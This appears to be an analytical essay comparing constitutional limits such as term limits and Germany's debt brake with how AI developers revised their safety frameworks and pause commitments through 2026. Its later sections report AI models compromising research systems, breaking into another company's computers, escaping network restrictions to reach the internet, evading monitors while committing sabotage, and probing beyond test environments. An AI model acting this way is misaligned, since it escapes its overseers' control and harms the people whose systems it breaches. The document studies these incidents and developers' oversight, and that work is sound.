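| Total | 60 | 40 |

Presidents' attempts to amend the constitution failed 15 times out of 40. Attempts that relied on courts, new constitutions or delayed elections failed only once in 14. One explanation is that an amendment is a public event, which gives opponents something to organise against. Popular resistance stopped the president in most of the failures. Protesters in Burkina Faso and Paraguay set fire to their parliaments, and Zambia's president, Frederick Chiluba, withdrew his support for an amendment the day before it was due in parliament because he realised it might lose.

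National courts stopped only one attempt to evade term limits, when Colombia's Constitutional Court blocked Álvaro Uribe's bid for a third term. Niger's court tried to stop the country's president but failed. In 30 percent of the successful attempts, courts helped the president stay. A court can enforce a term limit only if its judges are willing to rule against the president who wants to break it, and presidents who had packed their courts had no reason to fear such a ruling.

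Strict amendment procedures did not always help either. Rwanda required a three-quarters vote in each chamber and a referendum to change its presidential term limit, and Paul Kagame's supporters won all the votes easily. All sixteen proposals to abolish limits succeeded, but eleven of the fifteen proposals to add a term failed. Versteeg and colleagues think this is because the most powerful presidents are the ones who try to abolish limits. Some presidents also seek more than one change. Tajikistan raised President Emomali Rahmon's limit from one seven-year term to two in 2003 and removed it in 2016.

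Presidents escaped term limits on only 40 of 234 occasions, so the limits held 83 percent of the time. Some presidents would have left even without a limit because they were tired or expected to lose. Others may have wanted to stay but decided that trying was hopeless, and a count of attempts cannot show how many did.

A limit may also be more likely to hold if it is temporary. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to accept a limit that makes them leave temporarily than one that makes them leave for good, because they can hope to return. If the same is true of companies, a developer should be more willing to honour a pause with an end date than one that might last indefinitely.

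### Germany's debt brake

Germany's limit on government borrowing, known as the debt brake, shows how a rigid rule fares in a democracy with independent courts. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the governing coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats had enough votes to amend the constitution, and did so. The amendment limited the federal government's structural deficit, the deficit adjusted for the state of the economy, to 0.35 percent of national income, or €14 billion a year for an economy of €4 trillion. The full limit applied only from 2016, and the states had until 2020 to stop structural borrowing, so the politicians who voted for it were mostly restricting their successors.

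An escape clause in Article 115 of the Basic Law lets a majority of all members of the Bundestag suspend the borrowing limit in a natural disaster or an unusual emergency that is beyond the state's control and seriously harms its finances. The Bundestag must also adopt a plan to repay the extra debt. Suspending the rule therefore takes fewer votes than amending it, but only under conditions that a court can check.

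For several years the debt brake was easy to follow because the economy grew and interest rates fell. The federal government needed no new borrowing from 2014 to 2019, and public debt fell from about 80 percent of national income in 2010 to about 60 percent in 2019. The rule may have contributed to this, but low interest rates and growth would have reduced the debt burden without it.

The pandemic was the kind of emergency the clause was written for, and the Bundestag suspended the limit for 2020, 2021 and 2022. By the end of 2021, the government had not used all the pandemic borrowing that parliament had authorised. A new coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats wanted to spend more on climate policy, but it lacked the two-thirds majority needed to amend the limit, and the Free Democrats did not want to amend it. Early in 2022, the coalition passed a supplementary budget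 for 2021 that moved €60 billion of the unused pandemic borrowing into a climate fund for use in later years.

Shortly afterwards, Russia invaded Ukraine. By June 2022 the coalition and the Christian Democrats, now in opposition, had amended the constitution to allow a €100 billion fund for the armed forces outside the debt brake. The amendment took little more than three months. The two-thirds requirement hardly delayed it once most parties agreed that circumstances had changed.

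In the Federal Constitutional Court, 197 Christian Democrat members of the Bundestag challenged the climate fund, and on 15 November 2023 the court struck down the supplementary budget. The court found that the government had not adequately explained how the climate spending related to the pandemic, could not declare an emergency in one year to borrow for later ones, and had passed the budget after the year it covered was over. The government lost the €60 billion, and parliament had to suspend the limit for 2023 retrospectively to legalise other borrowing that the ruling had put in doubt.

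The coalition then struggled to agree on a budget. In November 2024 Chancellor Olaf Scholz dismissed his finance minister, Christian Lindner, who had refused to suspend the limit again, and the government collapsed. The Christian Democrats, led by Friedrich Merz, won the February 2025 election after campaigning to keep the debt brake.

Merz soon wanted to borrow heavily for defence and infrastructure, partly because he doubted that Europe could still rely on American protection. But the far-right AfD and the Left party had won 216 of the 630 seats in the new Bundestag, enough to block an amendment if they voted the same way. Merz's party, the Social Democrats and the Greens still had a two-thirds majority in the old Bundestag, which kept its powers until the new one met on 25 March. The Constitutional Court refused to stop the old Bundestag from meeting, and on 18 March, 512 of its 733 members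 voted for the amendment, 23 more than needed. The upper house, the Bundesrat, approved it three days later.

The amendment exempts most defence spending above 1 percent of national income from the debt brake. It also allows a separate €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate policy, and lets the states run a small structural deficit. The 0.35 percent limit is still in the constitution, but it now covers much less government spending.

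Over sixteen years, the rigid rule prevented one large attempt to get round it and forced the government to give up €60 billion. It also delayed extra borrowing for infrastructure by several years, moved spending into special funds, and in 2025 changed which parliament took the decision. A rule like Finland's, which requires a newly elected parliament to confirm the change, would have given the parties elected in 2025 a say. Merz would then have needed votes from the AfD or the Left. The Left was more open to borrowing for public investment than for weapons, so he might have got a different amendment. He could not have used Finland's exception for urgent matters, which requires a five-sixths majority, because his majority was well short of that.

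Whether the rule failed when it was amended in 2025 depends on what one wanted from it. Supporters of the amendment think Germany responded sensibly to a new threat. Critics object that politicians who had promised to keep the limit weakened it using a parliament that voters had just replaced. Either way, the limit had lasted long enough to make two governments change their plans.

### When the enforcers may be next

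Germany had already escaped a European limit on its borrowing without amending it. Under the Stability and Growth Pact of 1997, which Germany had demanded, EU countries agreed to keep their deficits below 3 percent of national income. A country using the euro could be fined up to 0.5 percent of national income, but only if the finance ministers of the other countries voted for each step towards the fine.

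France and Germany both broke the EU's 3 percent deficit limit. In November 2003, the European Commission recommended moving them a step closer to penalties, but too few ministers voted for it, and the ministers put the procedure on hold instead. The EU's Court of Justice annulled that decision in July 2004 but did not order the ministers to impose penalties. In 2005, governments made the Stability and Growth Pact more flexible. The 3 percent limit remained in a protocol to the EU treaties, where it was very hard to amend.

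The ministers responsible for punishing France and Germany represented countries that might need leniency later, and some may not have wanted to antagonise the two largest economies in the euro area. AI developers that promised to hold one another to a pause would be in a similar position. A small developer might hesitate to accuse a large one, especially if it expected to miss a deadline itself.

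### How far a company resembles a state

Many of the rules that protect constitutions depend on disagreement among the people who must approve a change. *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, another chapter by Tsebelis, gives the example of Mexico before 1994, when the ruling party, the PRI, held the required majority by itself and could change the constitution whenever it liked. A company's board is often closer to this than to a parliament with an organised opposition, so raising the required vote from four directors to five may achieve little. On Tsebelis's index, a second chamber with the same make-up as the first adds nothing to a constitution's rigidity. A safety committee made up of the board's own directors would probably add little protection either.

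This supports the view that a threshold does not bind if the developer can revise it alone. Presidents who wanted to stay in power almost always looked for a lawful way to change or reinterpret their term limits, and a developer with full control of its own text can change it more easily than any of them could. But the constitutional evidence does not support the stronger claim that a threshold binds only if nobody can revise it. Amendable term limits held in most cases when presidents reached them, and Germany's amendable debt brake cost a government €60 billion.

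The term-limit study is good evidence that a revisable threshold can bind if people react strongly enough to its revision, since public resistance did far more than courts to stop presidents. But a company's board may face resistance only from its own employees, and if they resign, fewer objectors remain inside. Resistance also takes time to form. Opponents of a constitutional amendment usually have weeks or months before the final vote, whereas Larkfield's board can act overnight. A public notice period would give opponents of a revision some of that time.

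Germany's debt brake partly supports the argument for keeping thresholds revisable. Its drafters did not foresee a pandemic followed by a war in Europe, and a rule without exceptions would have done serious harm. But Germany managed both emergencies with a narrow escape clause and a two-thirds vote. Developers who say they must be free to revise a threshold alone and immediately are asking for much more flexibility than Germany needed in 2020 or 2022.

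The record shows that an outsider who holds the threshold also needs someone with the right and a reason to bring a case. Germany's court could strike down the climate fund because the court was independent of the government and 197 opposition politicians had standing to sue and a political reason to do so. Few companies have anyone in that position. Larkfield could copy this arrangement by letting any two of its directors send a disputed ruling or revision to an outside panel before a release, provided the board could not revoke that right.

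A company also differs from a state in having a government above it. Nobody outside Germany could have enforced its debt brake in 2025, but a legislature can impose a threshold on Larkfield that its board has no power to amend, and courts can compel the company to obey. Comparisons with national constitutions therefore probably overstate the strength of a company's own amendment procedure and understate what an outside authority could do. The procedure is weaker in a company because constitutions depend on rivalries that a boardroom lacks.

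## How AI developers have rewritten their commitments

AI developers are free to change their own rules and have done so often. Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and six other developers have revised their frameworks at least once. Anthropic's history is the best documented. The clauses of its policy that matter most here are the promise to pause, the exception to that promise, and a promise to define each level of danger before Anthropic's models reached it.

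### Anthropic's pause commitment

The first version of the policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by how dangerous they were and what safeguards they needed. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its ability to build them outpaced its safety procedures.

In October 2024, the second version replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve quicker or simpler measures if they gave the same assurance. Zhu, who compared the two texts line by line, considers the change a weakening that Anthropic's account of the revision did not mention.

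Version 2.2, of May 2025, still kept part of the old commitment to pause. Anthropic would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" if a model in training proved as capable as one that needed that standard. GovAI treats the pause commitment as lasting until 2026, so careful readers disagree about when Anthropic began to loosen it.

They agree that the largest change came on 24 February 2026, with Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had begun by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped this sentence. Its nearest equivalent is a promise to "delay AI development and deployment as needed", which applies only under two conditions. Anthropic must have built, or be about to build, a model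 that could do or greatly speed up the work of a large, top-tier research team in a field important to international security. It must also have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

Anthropic therefore still has a kind of pause commitment, but it does not apply in a close race. Under this wording, Larkfield would not have to pause, because its rival is six weeks from releasing a comparable model.

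Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards. It promised to keep at least its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons, whatever its rivals did. It also promised to try seriously to match a competitor's stronger safeguards if it could at a similar cost. Staff can still report violations anonymously, and an outsider still checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures. But GovAI points out that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it could not keep even these promises.

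Anthropic issued four more versions by July. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), apparently still in force in December, has an appendix of commitments related to competitors, as version 3.0 did.

### The escape clauses

Anthropic's 2023 policy had an escape clause for an "extreme emergency". The example given was a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, when AI could help prevent it. The second version extended the clause to much more ordinary competition, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was "on track to imminently pass" one, without equivalent protection.

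OpenAI added a clause of its own in April 2025, in the second version of its Preparedness Framework. The three clauses compare as follows.

| Clause | What a rival has to do | What the company may do | What it must do in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1 (2023) | Develop AI so recklessly that global catastrophe is likely and imminent | Loosen its own restrictions | Consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case publicly |
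| Anthropic, version 2 (2024) | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards | Invest heavily in making the case for regulation to the US government |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Release a model rated High or Critical without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own safeguards | Announce the change, judge that it adds little to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |

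OpenAI's condition is the easiest for outsiders to check because a release is public, though they would still have to judge how dangerous the rival's model was and whether its safeguards were comparable. Anthropic's second clause could take effect before the rival had released anything, based on Anthropic's own guess about what the rival was building. Neither company appears to have used its clause.

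Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy turned an exception into the default. GovAI explains that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it might lower if competitors had weaker ones. Anthropic now starts from weaker safeguards and will adopt the stronger ones only if others do or if it has a clear lead.

Google DeepMind moved in a similar direction in September 2025, when it allowed itself to consider how much risk a model would add beyond what competitors' models already posed. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry, because each release with weak safeguards makes the next one look less dangerous.

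### Defining the next level in advance

In 2023, Anthropic defined AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) and promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", and to do the same for each higher level. If it had kept this promise, it would always have written the rules for a dangerous model before it had that model to sell.

The promise would have come due in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete, a newsletter by a freelance journalist, reported that Anthropic's policy at the time did not define ASL-4, although the company said it had ruled out the need for ASL-4 safeguards on the model. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed what the levels meant. Anthropic later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. According to Obsolete, the original promise had also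 covered "warning sign evaluations", tests meant to show that a model was getting close to ASL-4, which the current policy did not include.

Anthropic removed the promise about seven months before it would have had to keep it. Its main list of versions did not mention the removal, though a marked-up copy linked from the same page did. The spokesperson denied that the company could change its commitments at any time and pointed to its amendment procedure, which did not require any outsider's consent.

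One reader of the article pointed out that Anthropic had decided only that it could no longer rule out Opus 4 needing ASL-3 protections. On a strict reading, the model might not yet have "reached" ASL-3, so the old promise might not have applied.

Version 3.0 ended the practice of planning two levels ahead. Anthropic now specifies safeguards only for the next capability level, and regards specifying them for later levels as "overly rigid".

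### A broken promise or a permitted revision

The February 2026 change was a revision by the definitions used here, and GovAI adds that the escape clause had always made the pause conditional. But that clause covered the case where a rival lacked equivalent safeguards. It did not provide for Anthropic permanently abandoning its commitment to pause.

People who call the change a broken promise point partly to the policy's earlier description as a public commitment and partly to employees' assurances. GovAI thinks Anthropic let people believe the pause was binding and failed to correct them. Semafor reported that the company had "dropped its pledge". Months later, Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, included the change in a list of its failings. Mowshowitz discusses the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* and reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with his own list of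 decisions the company had made to its own disadvantage.

Obsolete had suggested in 2025 a distinction between clarifying the details of a commitment and reneging on it. Anthropic announced the February change as a replacement of promises it no longer considered realistic, which goes beyond clarification. A company can renege in this sense without a breach, which is why people who agree about what Anthropic did still disagree about what to call it.

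### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI disclosed its new escape clause in the framework's changelog, but it was less open about some other changes in 2025. In the 2023 text, OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for testing new models. The 2025 text left outside testing to OpenAI's discretion, and none of the twelve items in the changelog covered this change.

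On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework again. Most of the document dated from December 2023, and OpenAI thought it no longer suited its current models, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The announcement followed the July break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's finding that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company described the new measures as part of a wider tightening of standards, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

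OpenAI had already made some of its practices stricter. It now monitors every token (fragment of text) that its most capable models process during certain kinds of training, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This uses about 20 percent more computing power. Nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped in July because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do.

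As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not seem to have published the new framework. OpenAI ruled in *Path to Astra*, published two weeks after the announcement, that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold under the existing framework. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, and a safety review before each new stage of development. It does not mention a new framework. Until OpenAI publishes one, outsiders cannot tell whether it will turn these practices into commitments or loosen the thresholds that Astra crossed.

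### Thresholds that lost their numbers

Google DeepMind's threshold for automated research used to refer to AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In September 2025 the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, and it changed the comparison to "historical rates" and removed the 2x figure.

Suppose the rate of progress was 1 from 2020 to 2024, rose to 1.6 in 2025, and has now reached 2. Under the old wording, the rate has doubled from its 2020 to 2024 level, which matches the company's own example of a substantial acceleration. The new wording would allow the company to compare it with 2025 instead and find an increase of only 25 percent.

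A smaller edit may matter as much. The old threshold covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up research in this way, while the new one covers only a model that "has been used". A model capable of doubling the pace of research would therefore not cross the threshold until DeepMind had used it to do so.

xAI also removed a figure. Until June 2026, its condition for releasing a model was that it gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. The company replaced this with a general statement that it applies criteria for acceptable risk, and it published no account of the change.

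Meta's 2026 revision was more open. The old framework prohibited releasing a model rated high-risk, but the new one allows it if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. In its changelog, Meta describes the measure as changing from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations." The old framework had already called for safeguards to reduce the risk, so the practical difference may be smaller than the new label suggests.

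### How clearly developers promised to halt

A developer can weaken a promise only if it was reasonably firm. Stelling and colleagues think a safety framework should commit the developer to pausing development if it cannot achieve the safeguards the framework requires. They found that most developers instead used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for serious steps like pausing. The frameworks also often left unclear who would make the final decision or could veto it.

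Anthropic received the highest overall score, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A developer that adopted the industry's best practice on each point would have scored 54 percent. The scores predate Anthropic's February 2026 revision. They measure what a company wrote down, so a developer might act more or less carefully than its score suggests.

Vague promises also distort any count of revisions. If Larkfield promised to pause and later promised to "consider pausing", a researcher would record a weakening, but would record none for a rival that had only ever promised to consider pausing.

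### Counting the changes

Zhu's *Silent Revision*, from September 2026, is the first systematic count of changes to developers' frameworks. Zhu collected every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the duty is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result.

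The study found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them (75 percent), the developer weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document.

Zhu also asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of a revision could have learned about each change. On the strict measure, a change is silent unless the reader could tell that this specific commitment had changed and in which direction. On the lenient measure, it is silent only if the account did not mention that kind of commitment at all. If Larkfield shortened its specialist test from four weeks to one and announced that it had "updated its testing requirements", the change would be silent on the strict measure but not on the lenient one.

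The eight revisions that came with an account contained 392 material changes, including new commitments. Of these, 252 (64 percent) were silent on the strict measure and 118 (30 percent) on the lenient one.

| Revision | Existing commitments weakened, out of those materially changed | Silent, strict measure | Silent, lenient measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1 to 2 | 47 of 57 | 56% | 15% |
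| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3 | 56 of 60 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to version 2 | 30 of 32 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, version 2 to 3 | 17 of 23 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 to 3.1 | 6 of 16 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, version 1.1 to 2 | 11 of 24 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, version 1 to 2026 edition | 9 of 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 edition to version 2 | 11 of 15 | 71% | 25% |
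| xAI, four revisions | 43 of 66 | No account | No account |

Longer explanations did not make changes much easier to find. Anthropic explained version 3.0 in more than 14,000 words, but 58 of the 86 material changes were silent on the strict measure. One of these silent changes ended a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, its largest.

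On the strict measure, 70 percent of changes that weakened a commitment were silent, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened one. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33 and 30 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers seem about equally likely to mention both kinds of change in general terms, but more likely to give details when they strengthen a commitment.

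Zhu gives odds of about 1 in 45 that chance alone would produce a gap as large as the strict one. That calculation assumes the changes were independent, but the same people wrote many of them together. The pattern appeared in seven of the eight revisions, which would happen by luck about 3.5 percent of the time if each were a coin toss. But some of those revisions contained only two or four strengthenings, so a single case could have changed the comparison.

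### How far to trust the count

Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified all 710 commitments. Zhu then checked 244 individually and accepted the other 466 based on a spot check of 45. Claude repeated the classification three times, and Zhu re-examined the 249 cases where any new result differed from the earlier one. No second person classified any of the commitments independently, and Zhu had written the classification rules and proposed the hypothesis.

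Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty. They agreed closely with Zhu about whether a commitment had become weaker, but much less about whether the developer had announced the change properly. Agreement on the second question was about 0.6, below the usual minimum of 0.667, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The lenient figure is especially unreliable, since it fell from 53 to 30 percent during the checks, while the strict figure fell only from 67 to 64 percent. The finding that most changes weakened a commitment seems more reliable. The share was 77 percent before the checks, and it stays between 67 and 78 percent when any one company is left out.

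The 75 percent figure also excludes 173 new commitments, which makes the revisions look more one-sided than they were. Counting all of these as strengthenings would lower the share of changes that weakened a commitment to about 48 percent, but that would understate the weakening because some new commitments replace stronger ones. Anthropic, for example, added its reports and roadmap when it dropped its old pause commitment.

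The count also doesn't weight changes by importance. Dropping a pause commitment counts as one weakening, and so does holding a review every twelve months instead of every six. Nobody has applied the same method to bank rules or aircraft safety manuals, so it is hard to say whether AI developers are unusually bad at reporting their revisions.

### Whether a threshold was near

Several cases suggest a connection between when developers revise their commitments and how close their models are to a threshold, though Zhu did not compare the two. According to a comment on the Obsolete article, Anthropic weakened its security requirements about a week before it first switched on ASL-3 protections. OpenAI added its escape clause about three months before it first treated a model as High in biology.

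The February 2026 revision also came when one threshold was close. Under Anthropic's old policy, the next threshold for automated research was a model that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Reaching it would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks. Earlier that month, Anthropic had judged that its newest model had not reached it, while admitting how subjective such judgments had become. Version 3.0 removed this threshold and kept only one that was harder for a model to reach. Anthropic said it wanted to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels".

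These dates are weaker evidence than they look, because large developers are nearly always testing something important. If a company runs a major test every four months, and critics suspect any revision made in the two months before one, half of all revisions would look suspicious even if the company chose their dates at random.

Apart from temptation, a company may revise a rule as a threshold approaches because it finds, on trying to apply the rule, that it is badly drafted. Zhu did not find the roughly equal numbers of tightened and loosened rules that one might expect if a company were simply learning. But a company learning in good faith would mostly loosen its rules if the first drafts were deliberately cautious. Version 3.0 was already under discussion in January 2025, which shows that Anthropic did not invent the change in response to one model, although its staff could by then have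 foreseen that some requirements would become a problem.

In two cases in 2026, a company declared a threshold met after saying it would or might rewrite its policy, which complicates the view that companies change the rules to avoid crossing thresholds. OpenAI had already announced its rewrite when it ruled that Astra was Critical under the old framework. Ghosts in the Machine's news digest *Anthropic* (2026) reports that in early November, Anthropic told investors it might "imminently meet" its research threshold and might rewrite the policy. About a week later, Anthropic declared the threshold met, apparently without rewriting the policy first, though it had narrowed the threshold that July. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promising a report on where the company stood against its policy.

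Changelogs leave out weakenings more often than other changes, but this pattern is no better as evidence of motive. Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. One is that the people who write a changelog know only about the changes they meant to make. This would explain why accounts are incomplete, but not why weakenings are missing more often. The other is that organisations advertise the rules that make them look good and say less about the ones they relax. That fits the pattern better, but it need not involve any plan to deceive, because the writers may just be proud of what they have added. To learn why a company changed a particular clause, a researcher would need its drafts, board minutes and internal messages, which outsiders rarely see unless a court orders the company to produce them.

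## What AI developers did when stopping was costly

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached the highest danger level in its safety framework, and that it was pausing some of the work. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing down a model because of its cyber abilities. The case is a useful test of a pause commitment because OpenAI badly wanted to sell the model and released it less than four weeks later.

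### What OpenAI had promised

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without human help. It is also Critical if, given only a goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target. Under the framework, OpenAI is to "halt further development" of such a model until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

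OpenAI had not yet decided what that standard was. A LessWrong critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, made this complaint soon after the new version appeared. Under the clause, OpenAI had therefore promised a halt that it could end by working out what it would need.

### From the July incident to the release

OpenAI began halting work before anyone there had publicly linked Astra to the Critical level. On 20 July, it shut down a service it used for training after finding that its agents had compromised its research systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause also covered some of Astra's training, although Astra had played no part in that month's attack on Hugging Face.

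On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from tests and expert opinion that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. The next day, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing only the Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 18 August, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that many Astra workloads were still paused and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold.

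OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, at most 39 days after the July shutdown. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical and, in the same post, judged its safeguards good enough for release. The rollout began on 3 September, 27 days after the warning, with only a "handful of partners" getting the most advanced cyber abilities (Fortune, 2026).

### Whether OpenAI kept its word

Whether OpenAI obeyed the instruction to halt depends on when the duty began. If it began on 1 September, when OpenAI ruled that Astra was Critical, the company did not have to halt, because it had already decided which safeguards it wanted. But a model can reach the Critical level before anyone rules that it has. If Astra already had these abilities in early August, OpenAI had to halt fully until it had specified its standard, and it halted only partially. On 18 August it described security requirements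 it had "defined and started implementing" over the previous weeks.

OpenAI seems to have reinterpreted an order to halt development as applying only to work that fell short of its new controls. This is defensible, since a company may need to study a model under strict controls to learn what safeguards the model needs.

The framework also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during development. OpenAI isolated its test environments, encrypted the model and monitored its behaviour. On 1 September OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient for release, but it did not explicitly say they were sufficient for development. Nineteen days later, a research model bypassed the company's network restrictions and reached the internet. That model may not have been Critical, in which case the clause did not cover it, but the episode suggests that OpenAI's research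 environments were less secure than the company had believed.

The release clause required OpenAI only to judge that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI judged that they did. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, and further filters backed up the refusals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and could sometimes commit certain kinds of sabotage undetected when testers told it to. The framework sets no figure for "sufficiently", so outsiders cannot check whether 91.5 percent was enough.

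The 2025 version had dropped OpenAI's earlier rule that a model could be released only if its risk was rated "medium" or lower after safeguards. Astra might have passed under the old rule, but OpenAI would have had to claim publicly that the remaining risk was medium.

OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update. OpenAI announced a rewrite in August, and at the end of September it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". Because OpenAI had only stated an expectation, it broke no promise. But an update on time would have put the Critical standard in writing before OpenAI had a Critical model to sell. Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 in advance, which it abandoned, would have served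 a similar purpose.

The threshold's effect is harder to judge because the July incident had already slowed OpenAI down. But some of OpenAI's new measures followed directly from the finding of 7 August. Before then, it required its new monitoring only for reinforcement learning and for evaluations in which models could use tools. Afterwards, it required the monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, and it applied its strictest security rules to all Astra work. So the threshold made the work slower and more expensive but did not stop it.

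OpenAI warned that the safeguards might also wrongly interrupt customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). On 5 November OpenAI released a second Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers, CNA reported. By that point, a Critical rating seems to have determined who could use a model more than whether OpenAI could keep developing it.

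### The other stops of 2026

OpenAI's September halt was broader than its response to the threshold. After the 20 September incident, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It had teams of its own agents try to break out of its research environments, and some found ways to reach the internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It has also built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of being told to, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports.

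OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Anthropic described the stops it had made that summer in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, a month after it disclosed that its models had breached real systems during evaluations. In late November it confirmed a six-week delay to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model. It said the decision had nothing to do with any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report.

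| Stop | Trigger | Length | Scope | Stated cost | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, September halt | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | A competitive cost, with no figure | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | No end date known | One public release | Slower releases | OpenAI |
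| Anthropic, summer stops | Breaches during evaluations | Several weeks | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | None known | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, pretraining delay | No incident, according to the company | Six weeks | Pretraining of new frontier models | None known | Anthropic |

Developers also released some models in a restricted form. In June, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its most cyber-capable model, and a company executive called the release "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic gave up some sales this way but did not stop any research.

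### Pausing without a promise

Anthropic paused some of its own work within about six months of dropping its unconditional pause commitment. This doesn't contradict its argument against halting development alone while rivals overtook it, because the summer pauses covered only certain evaluations and training environments. But they show that a company can pause without having promised to.

This is weak evidence about whether promises bind. If Anthropic's leaders thought these stops were sensible, G in the earlier inequality was below zero, and they would have stopped with or without a pause commitment. OpenAI may also have made its July and September stops without a commitment to do so. Its halt clause didn't apply to either stop, because the clause covers models that cross a threshold and both stops followed security failures.

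Incidents prompted more stops than thresholds did, partly because incidents are harder to explain away. A company can argue for weeks over whether a test result means a model is Critical, but not over whether its agents broke into another company's computers. In the inequality, an incident raises i, the difficulty of adopting a convenient reading of the evidence. An incident also shows engineers what to repair, so the company can estimate when the pause will end.

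The 2025 framework also had no thresholds for much of what went wrong. It lists long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards as research areas. These may call for extra safeguards in a model already rated High or Critical, but they cannot trigger a halt by themselves. In July, OpenAI described a new model that kept looking for ways to act outside its test environment when earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. A model could do this without crossing any of the framework's thresholds.

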